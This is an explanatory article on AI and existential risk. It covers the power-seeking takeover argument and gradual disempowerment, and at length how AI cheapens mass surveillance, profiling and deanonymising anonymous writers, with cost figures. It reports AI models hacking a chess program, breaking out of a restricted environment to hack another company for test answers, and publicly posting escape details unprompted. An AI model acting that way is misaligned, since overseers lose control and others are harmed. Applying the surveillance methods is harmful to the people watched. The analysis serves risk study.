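# Mass surveillance and human disempowerment as catastrophic outcomes of advanced AI

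## What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not people survive it. Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply the term to human extinction. They also apply it to a future in which billions of people are alive, and many may be healthy and well fed, but a single regime governs them all and neither they nor their descendants can ever replace it or change its rules.

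The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines it as a risk that threatens either to cause the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or to ruin, drastically and permanently, its potential for "desirable future development". An empty world meets the first condition, and a world under a permanent regime can meet the second. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which covers both.

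Bostrom classifies risks by scope (how many people and generations a disaster reaches) and severity (how badly it affects them). He calls a risk existential when it reaches all or almost all future generations and its severity is "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) lists death and a lifetime prison sentence among the equivalents for one person.

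Under these definitions, a catastrophe is existential mainly because of the future that people lose. Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war. His reason was that only the second war would end human history, and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for that long, at least 10¹⁶ human lives are still possible (a billion people times a billion years, divided by roughly a century per life). A regime that never ended could also deprive people of most of what those lives might have held, though how bad that would be compared with extinction depends on what life under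 the regime is like.

### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what they lock in, or make practically impossible to reverse. Extinction locks in a world without humans, and unrecoverable collapse locks in a world without civilisation. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described survivors on a ruined planet who can only ever live as foragers. According to an entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), a collapse must be both global and irreversible to qualify, and a global collapse from which people recover is a lesser disaster.

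Ord's remaining type is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum's entry on the subject defines an enforced dystopia as one that some people want, a desired dystopia as one that most want, and an undesired dystopia as one that nobody wants. A permanent dictatorship is the obvious example of an enforced dystopia. A future in which people gradually lose power would more likely be undesired, since it could come about without anyone choosing it.

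Bostrom himself divides existential catastrophes differently, into four classes, and a dictatorship can fall into two of them. Which one depends largely on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", meaning productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A world regime that blocks new technology would count as permanent stagnation, while one that develops the technology and uses it to oppress people would count as "flawed realization". The other two classes are extinction and the later ruin of a technologically mature civilisation that had good prospects.

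### Why permanence matters

Extinction is permanent, but dictatorships have so far tended to end, and one that falls after eighty terrible years still leaves most of the future open. Calling a dictatorship an existential catastrophe is therefore a claim about all the time that follows it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that permanence needs its own evidence. A society's failure to recover by some date shows only that the damage has lasted until then. A claim of permanence also requires an explanation of why recovery would stay out of reach.

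The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers several ways to make the definition exact. One of them counts an event C as an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future, which averages over possible futures, weighted by how probable each is on the available evidence. E[V | C] is the same average assuming C happens. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but finds 50% reasonable too. C qualifies as an existential catastrophe if it would reduce expected value by nearly as much as extinction would.

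Whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe depends heavily on how likely it is to be permanent. In an example with invented numbers, extinction scores 0 and the future that people now expect scores 100. A dictatorship then takes over the world. If it lasts forever, the future is worth 5, and if it falls, the future is worth 100 again. If the regime has a 97% chance of lasting, the expected value drops to about 8, and the takeover qualifies even at the 90% threshold. If an equally cruel regime has a 60% chance of lasting, the expected value drops to 43, and the takeover qualifies only at the 50% threshold.

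Greaves also describes a case called "Secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship takes over the world and a resistance forms that rationally hopes to win. AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Under the formula above, the day people discovered the truth would count as an existential catastrophe, because the discovery is such strong evidence of a bad future. Greaves thinks it better to count the original takeover as the catastrophe and the discovery as evidence of it, and so favours a definition based on what an event causes instead of what it indicates. In practice, people living under a permanent dictatorship might never be able to tell that it was permanent. Even if they could, there would be no next time in which to apply the lesson, as Ord told Fitch about existential risks in general.

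### Threat models and the AI takeover argument

A threat model describes the particular steps by which AI could lead to a catastrophe, which a definition of catastrophe leaves open. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares threat modeling to NASA's planning for space missions, in which engineers look for failures plausible enough to study or prevent without having to show that any of them will happen. Some threat models include arguments for their assumptions about the future, while others only describe what would follow from them, so their conclusions depend on whether those assumptions are right. Sienicki and Sienicki add that every step needs separate support, and that blocking one essential step lowers the risk along that path, though other paths may stay open.

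The best-known threat model is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from humans, usually because their goals conflict with ours. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), sets out the argument in six premises, which condense into five steps.

1. Companies build highly capable systems that pursue goals. Carlsmith has in mind systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they have a fairly accurate picture of what gaining power would do for them. Such systems would be worth a great deal of money, so the incentive to build them is strong.
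2. Some of these systems acquire goals that their developers did not intend. Developers shape a modern AI system through training and cannot write its goals in directly. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, a guide from a careers organisation, gives two small examples. Models told only to win at chess hacked the program so that it declared checkmate, and a system trained to win a racing game learned to chase a coin that had always lain along the route.
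3. Power is useful for almost any goal. Money, computing resources and continued operation help a system whatever it is trying to do, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A system with the wrong goals therefore has a reason to gain power and to resist correction.
4. The attempt succeeds. In one route that 80,000 Hours sketches, companies run hundreds of millions of copies of a system that works at roughly human level. The copies share a concealed aim, earn money, do research, and come to control enormous resources.
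5. Humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. These endings are connected. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that people who care about human survival now make many of the decisions that shape civilisation. If AI systems with no such concern made them instead, one protection against extinction would be gone.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022 he raised the figure to above 10%. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable, and it is best read as one careful person's judgement.

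The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the third step. Power may well help an agent reach its goals, but it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of disempowering everyone. Thorstad observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The takeover argument depends on AI systems having no comparable restraint. Thorstad argues that the known cases of training gone wrong fall far short of that, and that many involve very simple systems. He also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

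The GPT-4o exchange is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question about ethics is a poor guide to how it acts during a task. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke out of their restricted environment, which nobody had asked them to do, and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models gained access they were not meant to have because it helped with their task, which is the third step on a very small scale but still far from a bid for lasting power. The evaluation group METR noted in May 2026 that no major AI company had reported clear evidence of systems seeking "long-term power". 80,000 Hours warns against taking much comfort from this, because such evidence might not appear early on and could be harder to detect later. Thorstad's main objection still stands, because nobody has yet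 shown that the usefulness of power would lead AI systems to seek it on a catastrophic scale.

### Two routes without an AI takeover

Disempowerment is the loss of the ability to run one's own life or to influence how society develops. In the takeover argument, it is the outcome for people after AI systems have seized power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the term for a process that involves no seizure. AI gradually replaces human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state, and human influence over all three weakens as it does. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses this account alongside Bales's work on takeover because both describe people losing control. That is a fair grouping by outcome, though Bales separates three senses of disempowerment even there. The causes are quite different, since stopping a hostile system from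 seizing power would not stop a company from willingly replacing its staff with AI.

AI is already capable and common enough for both uses of the word to matter. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use it. The strongest systems work as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and in some cases it diagnoses patients at least as well as doctors. Control over these systems is imperfect. According to 80,000 Hours, when Anthropic tested its model Mythos Preview by telling it to get out of a restricted environment and email a researcher, the model did so and then posted details of its method on several public websites without being told to.

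If developers learn to make AI systems do exactly what their operators want, the second step of the takeover argument fails, but the danger of misuse could grow. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that a system that faithfully pursues human goals will pursue the goals of whoever commands it, and that plausibly nobody is trustworthy enough to hold that much power. For example, a government could use AI to watch its entire population, find its opponents before they can organise, and become a dictatorship that no force inside or outside the country can end.

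In the other scenario, firms, governments and audiences choose AI over people because it is cheaper or better, and each choice may be reasonable when they make it. Eventually the institutions that people depend on no longer need people, who by then have lost the means to steer them. This can happen without a tyrant or an acute disaster such as a war or crash. Sienicki and Sienicki define the total risk as the probability of an existential outcome with a civilisation-scale catastrophe plus the probability of an existential outcome without one. Anyone who counts only the disasters when estimating this risk assumes, usually without argument, that the second probability is zero.

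## Mass surveillance and what AI adds to it

Mass surveillance means collecting and analysing information about a whole population, without prior suspicion of the individuals in it. A government would have to do both to find its opponents before they could organise. Until recently, governments could collect far more information than they could analyse, but AI makes the analysis much cheaper.

In targeted surveillance, police pick a suspect, often get a warrant, and tap that person's phone. Mass surveillance collects everybody's data first and then uses it to identify suspects.

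Collection alone does not meet the definition of mass surveillance. London has cameras everywhere, but nobody is watching what they record, as the journalist James Ball (2026) points out in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*. Stored recordings still matter, because an agency that keeps them can return to them years later with better tools.

Social control, which is distinct from surveillance, means using rewards, punishments and restrictions to change how people behave. A state can control people without watching them closely, for example by closing newspapers and banning strikes. It can also watch them and not act on what it sees. AI could greatly improve surveillance and still leave a government short of police, prisons or loyal officials.

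### The shortage of readers

East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) tried to watch a whole society using human labour. Its officers opened letters, eavesdropped on critics of the regime, secretly broke into their flats and disrupted opposition groups. By the end of the 1980s, the ministry had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial informants, according to the BStU, the agency that looked after the Stasi's files until 2021. East Germany had roughly 16.4 million people, so there was one employee for every 180 of them, or one employee or informant for every 59. Many of the staff guarded officials or checked passports, so fewer were available to read letters and listen to conversations. The surviving documents run to more than 111 kilometres, according to *Tasks and Structure*, a guide from Germany's federal archives. This surveillance did not save the ministry,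 and protesters stormed its Berlin headquarters in January 1990.

Electronic interception made communications easier to collect but did little to help agencies read them. By 2004 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had gathered 85 billion records of phone and online calls. It was also badly short of linguists who could understand what it had captured, as The Intercept (2016) reported from the agency's internal newsletter. In other internal documents, which The Intercept (2015) published, some NSA staff worried that the policy of collecting everything was getting in the way of finding terrorists.

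British agencies also collected more than they could examine. In 2010 officials at MI5, the domestic security service, warned ministers' departments that it could collect "significantly more than it is able to exploit fully". The Intercept (2016) obtained a draft of that warning, and a study of an interception programme called PRESTON, from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked the agency's documents in 2013. In six months PRESTON captured more than 5 million calls, messages and other communications, 97% of which officials never viewed. The agencies could not keep up even though PRESTON was a targeted programme that included people only if a minister had signed a warrant.

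The shortage of officials to read messages gave ordinary people some protection. A government could hold someone's messages for years, but officials were very unlikely to ever read them unless that person had already attracted attention. Because no law provided this protection, it could disappear without any change in the law.

### What the reading would cost now

Suppose a government wanted to read 10,000 words a day from each of 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States. That comes to 3.3 trillion words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in eight hours, so the job would take 27.5 million full-time readers, or one person in twelve. At $15 an hour, they would cost $3.3 billion a day.

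Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about 0.75 words, according to Orbit's *OpenAI API Pricing 2026* (2026). At that rate, 3.3 trillion words make 4.4 trillion tokens. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists a price of $0.20 per million input tokens for that model, a cheap one meant for high-volume work. The newer GPT-6 Luna cost half as much in October 2026, according to CostBench's price tracker, *OpenAI API Usage Pricing*, and customers who can wait for their results get another 50% off. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Terra, a more capable model that costs $2 per million tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

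| Reader | Cost of one day's reading |
| --- | ---: |
| 27.5 million people at $15 an hour | $3.3 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $8.8 million |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $880,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $440,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna with delayed results | $220,000 |

AI companies also charge for the text a model writes, at a higher rate than for the text it reads. If GPT-6 Luna wrote a 100-token note about every person every day, that would add about $16,500 a day. At the standard rate, reading and note-writing together would cost around $167 million a year, or about a seventh of a cent per person per day. A government could also have the cheap model read everything and pass the most suspicious 1% to Terra, which would add about $88,000 a day.

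These prices are falling quickly. Before July 2026, when OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, the same day's reading would have cost over $4 million. OpenAI said the cut could make large-scale document analysis economical to run broadly. It had business customers in mind, but a police ministry would save just as much. If OpenAI refused to serve the ministry, the government could use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Axios reports that cheap Chinese models of this kind are one source of the pressure on prices.

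The sum covers only the price of reading words the government already has. People speak many of their 10,000 words aloud, and send others through apps whose encryption keeps even the app's owner from reading them. To get these words, a state would have to plant microphones, hack phones or force companies to weaken their products. The sum also leaves out the model's mistakes and the work of acting on its results. If the model flagged one person in a thousand each day, officials would have 330,000 people a day to look into, more than three times the Stasi's full-time staff. The price of reading is no longer a serious obstacle for a rich state, but getting the data and acting on it are still difficult.

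### Recognising faces and vehicles

Many of the records a state can collect are pictures. Face recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person give similar lists. The software compares the new list with those in a database and reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for, but it also wrongly matches more strangers who resemble them.

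Plate readers do something similar for cars. A roadside camera photographs each passing vehicle, and software turns the number plate into text and stores it with the time and place. Records from many cameras together can show where a car's owner sleeps, works and worships. The software can also read the words on a bumper sticker, which is no harder than reading a plate. *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance* (Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a woman driving to a peaceful protest in Chicago whose pro-immigration bumper sticker sets off an automatic alert.

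### Linking records

A plate number, a delivery address and a username can reveal much more together than separately. People were combining such details before modern AI. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) recount the best-known results in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, birth date and sex single out 87% of Americans. Another team found that four times and places single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

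To identify a person it has singled out, an agency needs another record in which the same details appear with a name. People create such records constantly. In Ball's example, someone uses an X account once to log in to a delivery service, which ties an anonymous profile to a home address.

Older methods needed data arranged in consistent columns. Language models can work with forum posts, chat logs and other free-form text, where people reveal the most about themselves.

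### Inferring private traits

People also reveal facts they never state. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) describe a commuter who complains online about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

To measure this ability, the researchers collected 520 public Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments, from groups where people tend to mention personal details. They read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could establish about eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of, then asked nine language models to guess the same traits from the comments alone.

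GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its top three guesses matched in about 95%. It was most accurate on sex, at almost 98%, and least accurate on income, at 62.5%. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models did this 240 times faster than human readers would, at a hundredth of the cost. After a commercial tool had deleted every place, name, date and number it could detect, GPT-4 still guessed 55% of locations correctly, down from 86%.

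These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, because the researchers had no independent record of who the users were. The profiles also came from groups the researchers picked for being revealing, so someone who posts only about football scores would be harder to profile. But GPT-4 is more than three years old, and a later test, *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), found that six newer models clearly beat human participants in accuracy and speed on invented profiles with pictures as well as posts.

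AI models can also infer some private traits from a person's voice. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 audio models on eight such traits, and the open-source ones identified a speaker's gender correctly about 93% of the time. When the models had only a transcript of the same speech, their accuracy fell below random guessing, so the clues were in the sound of the voice.

A chatbot can also draw personal details out of people in conversation. Staab and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to act as a friendly conversation partner while secretly trying to learn the user's age, sex and location. In 224 conversations with simulated users who were told not to reveal this information, GPT-4 identified 59% of the details correctly.

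*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes a tool that writers can use to protect a text against such guesses. On real Reddit posts, it cut the accuracy of open-source models to below 5%. Only part of the method works against closed models, and it reduced their accuracy by less. Writers also have to use the tool before anyone copies the text, so it can't protect the years of posts that agencies and companies already hold.

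### Identifying anonymous authors

Police gain more from learning a government critic's name than from learning that she is a married nurse in her forties. Deanonymisation means attaching a real identity to an anonymous text, or showing that two accounts belong to the same person. Lermen and colleagues ran the main experiments on how well language models do this.

They report recall, the share of findable people whom the system identifies correctly, and precision, the share of its guesses that are right. A system that guesses only when its confidence is very high will have high precision and lower recall.

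In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no answer for nearly all the others, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers compare the work to hours of effort by a human investigator.

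For larger numbers of people, the researchers built a system that summarises profiles, searches a database for similar ones and has a model judge the best candidates. It had to find the accounts of 987 LinkedIn members among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, it found 45% of the accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

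The system linked far fewer people when they had revealed less. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in different communities, it linked only 2.8% of them at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it linked 3% of users who had mentioned a single film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are making little effort to stay anonymous. A dissident who shares no personal details would be harder to find. The researchers also tried the agent on people who had expected anonymity. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had described their past research, though nobody could confirm these matches for certain.

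Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 artificial interviews so that the right answers would be known. They based the interviews on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to public pages about themselves. The five strongest of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of cases. Two of the five used open-weight models, so a government could get the best performance in the test without an American company's permission. When the strongest systems reported high confidence in a name, they were right 89–97% of the time, which would let a user discard most of the bad guesses without checking them.

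The same researchers searched for matches across all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's wider collection, which covered other workers as well as scientists, and verified 43 matches (3.4%). The true rate may be higher, since some correct matches were probably impossible to verify. Still, the gap between 3.4% and 48% is a good reason to doubt that models can already name half of all anonymous writers. The people in the artificial interviews all had a public profile to find.

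Wen and Li also tested a common safeguard, instructing the model to respect privacy. On a sample of interviews that models could identify, this cut average accuracy from 75% to 22%. In 37% of the answers that withheld the name, however, the system had found it during its search, so whoever controls the system could read it in the search records.

At $1 to $4 per account, profiling every account in a large country would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but profiling a few thousand accounts that criticise the president would cost less than one investigator's salary.

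### Documented use

The clearest documented case of mass surveillance leading to punishment comes from Xinjiang, in western China, and it predates today's language models. Police there built a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officers' reports. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the police app that connects to the platform and published an analysis in 2019. The app prompted officers to investigate people for behaviour as ordinary as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door. Leaked government documents, which an international group of journalists published later that year, show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to political education camps and detained another 706 as criminal suspects.

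In the United States, private companies collect much of the data. Local police use cameras from Flock to track number plates, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software from Palantir, a data analysis firm, to find and detain immigrants, according to The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026). In 2025 the government also reportedly used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts in order to revoke visas.

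American agencies can also buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, which critics call the commercial-data loophole. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to force a phone company to hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. Phone apps collect similar information and sell it to data brokers, who resell it. The government reads the law as requiring no warrant when an agency buys from a broker, because nobody has been forced to hand anything over. Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media told The Intercept that this is "a way to sidestep warrant requirements".

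The commercial data loophole is older than language models, but they make it more useful. Brokers sell enormous, messy files, and piecing together one person's life from them used to take skilled analysts. The lawyer Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, argues that the Pentagon's access to commercial models gives it a powerful tool it could use against Americans. Domestic surveillance was one of the uses at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

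US law lets intelligence agencies intercept the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, and messages from Americans who write to them end up in the same databases. Rules limit how officials may search these databases for Americans. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using language models on this material erodes those rules. For example, an analyst who asks a model to summarise a foreign network could learn about the Americans in it without typing an American's name.

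British police in London and South Wales use live face recognition, which scans every face in a crowd and checks it against a list of wanted people. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to point the cameras.

Much less is publicly known about Britain's intelligence agencies. The Snowden documents show that GCHQ, which intercepts communications, had a programme called MILKWHITE that gave MI5, the police and the tax authority access to large stores of metadata. Metadata records who contacted whom and when, and GCHQ's also included people's locations and browsing histories. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the campaign group Privacy International, had to rely on leaks, public statements and procurement notices for its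 account of what the agencies do now. It concludes that they "appear to be" using AI to map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. The firmest evidence is a 2024 statement by the heads of MI6 and the CIA that their agencies use AI to summarise material and find key information in a "sea of data".

### What people fear but have not documented

None of these sources documents a government running a language model over the private messages of its whole population. Ball describes a similar scenario as a hypothetical. In it, the FBI uses hundreds of AI personas to join protesters' group chats, matches the members to their real names and purchases, and has face recognition ready before anyone reaches the street. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could use deanonymisation against dissidents and journalists, but do not report that any has.

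Ball argues that the technology for all this already exists, and that pervasive surveillance is now a matter of "policy and budget priorities alone". The cost calculation supports him on the budget, but he is less convincing on the technology, because encryption still keeps many conversations out of reach and error rates remain a technical problem. Policy can also be a real obstacle. Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, describes opposition to Flock's cameras from across the American political spectrum.

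The lack of documents is only weak evidence that governments are holding back. Intelligence agencies work in secret, and the public learned about the NSA's collection programmes years after they began, because one contractor leaked the files.

### False positives

A false positive is an innocent person the system flags, or someone it wrongly names as the author of a post. When a government is looking for a small share of the population, even an accurate system will mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose that 3,300 of 330 million people are planning an attack, and that a model detects 99% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 3,267 plotters and about 330,000 innocent people, so about 99% of the people it flags will be innocent.

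Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for precision in their own setting, where many anonymous accounts have no match in the database at all:

Precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. TPR is the share of those that the system matches correctly, and FMR is the share it matches to the wrong person. FPIR is the share of accounts without a match that the system still links to someone. As π shrinks, the last term dominates, and precision falls sharply unless FPIR is extremely small.

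They calculate that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, their system would find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. This calculation depends on the system having made no wrong guesses at that threshold among the roughly 5,000 test accounts without a match. A single wrong guess would put the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.0002 and precision at about 4%. The system may be as good as they think, but 5,000 accounts are too few to show that it would make almost no wrong guesses among millions.

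For a government that wants to stop a few dangerous people, false positives mainly limit how useful surveillance is, because investigators waste time on innocent people. MI5 had a similar problem when its staff had too much raw material to get through. A second check by a better model can shorten the list of people flagged, but it helps little when both models make the same mistakes.

Face recognition errors can lead police to arrest innocent people. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter on video. They held him for about 30 hours. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face recognition in 2019, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as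 for white ones. Algorithms have improved since then, but the police still have to decide how much to trust a match.

Errors hold a government back more when it has to answer for them. Prosecutors who must convince a judge will lose cases if their evidence is poor, and people like Williams can sue. A dictatorship can detain everyone on the list and accept that most are harmless. In the leaked week from Xinjiang, officials detained or sent to camps two thirds of the people the platform had flagged, which suggests they did little careful checking. Mistakes may even help such a regime, because people who know the system sometimes flags the innocent have a reason to avoid anything that might look like dissent.

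## The argument that AI surveillance could make dictatorship permanent

People afraid of looking like dissenters are unlikely to start a revolution, but a permanent dictatorship would also have to be safe from generals, rivals for the leadership and foreign armies. The argument that AI could make a regime that safe has four premises.

1. Dictatorships end through revolt, defection by officials or soldiers, a change of leader, economic failure or outside pressure.
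2. AI could close each of these routes.
3. A regime that had closed them at home could take over the world, or at least become safe from its rivals.
4. It could then last indefinitely.

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan distinguishes totalitarian regimes, which try to remake how people think and live, from ordinary authoritarian ones, which have often lasted longer. The technologies that worried him were mainly brain scans, genetic screening and life extension for dictators. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives AI the central role and says a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself.

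### How dictatorships have ended

Most dictators who lose power by force lose it to people close to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16.

A regime can outlive its leader, so the figures for regimes are different. In their Foreign Affairs essay *The Digital Dictators*, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright (2020) report that coups ended about a third of the 198 authoritarian regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, while mass protests ended about 16%. Coups ended only about 9% of the regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017, and protests ended twice as many. Preventing revolt therefore matters more to a dictatorship now than it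 did during the Cold War.

Caplan examines three totalitarian regimes. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany after twelve years, and Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and both had successors who relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned Chinese farming to private hands. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev as leader. His moderate reforms ran out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up six years later.

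Economic failure weakened these regimes less than one might expect. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He argues that totalitarian rule ended because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain it. They had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could keep its future leaders from learning this by cutting the country off, as North Korea has, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind its rivals.

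This history supports the first premise as a description of the past, but it includes few cases. Caplan himself says the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it counts as roughly one observation. The list of routes may also be incomplete, because a regime that depended on AI could fail in ways that no earlier regime could, for example through a software fault that all its security systems shared.

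### Why closing one route is not enough

Caplan argued that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". In his view, totalitarian regimes were already very stable as long as their leaders believed in them. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to the regime came from secret sceptics who rose through the party.

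An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the routes that stay open. Suppose that each year a regime has a 1% risk of falling to a revolt, a 2% risk of falling to a coup and a 1% risk of falling to an outside enemy. If these risks add up and never change, the regime's chance of surviving for t years is

S(t) = (1 − r)ᵗ

where r is the total yearly risk.

| Remaining risks | Total yearly risk | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
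| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Revolt, coups and outside enemies | 4% | 2% | Almost zero |
| Coups and outside enemies | 3% | 5% | Almost zero |
| Revolt and outside enemies | 2% | 13% | Almost zero |
| Outside enemies only | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| A small risk from all sources together | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

Ending revolts alone raises a regime's chance of lasting a century from about 2% to about 5%. Ending coups as well raises it to about 37%. On these numbers, Caplan is right that surveillance of ordinary citizens would achieve little by itself, but it would help much more if the regime had already removed the threats from its generals and its neighbours.

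Real risks change over time and affect one another. The danger rises when a leader dies, and a lost war can set off a coup. One technology may also reduce several risks at once, since software that finds protest organisers can also find officers plotting a coup. The example therefore cannot be used to predict how long any actual regime would last.

### Evidence on surveillance and revolt

Surveillance should help a government most against revolt, because large numbers of people have to find one another and coordinate before they can threaten it. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this with face recognition in China. They combined data on 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, found through a database of news reports, with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges*. After unrest in an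 area, the local police bought more face recognition technology.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because police buy cameras where they expect unrest. A simple comparison could therefore make cameras look useless or even harmful. To get around this, the researchers used the weather, which affects whether people protest and which officials cannot control. In areas where police had already bought a lot of face recognition, weather that usually favours protest was followed by less unrest than elsewhere.

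This is better evidence than a plain correlation, but it has limits. Although the weather is random, the cameras were not placed at random, and areas that bought more of them may also have policed protests better in other ways. The researchers adjusted for local wealth and other differences, but could not adjust for all of them. A count taken from news reports will also miss protests that censors keep out of the news. Most importantly, these were local incidents under a government in no danger of falling, so the study measures how surveillance affects unrest, not how long a regime lasts.

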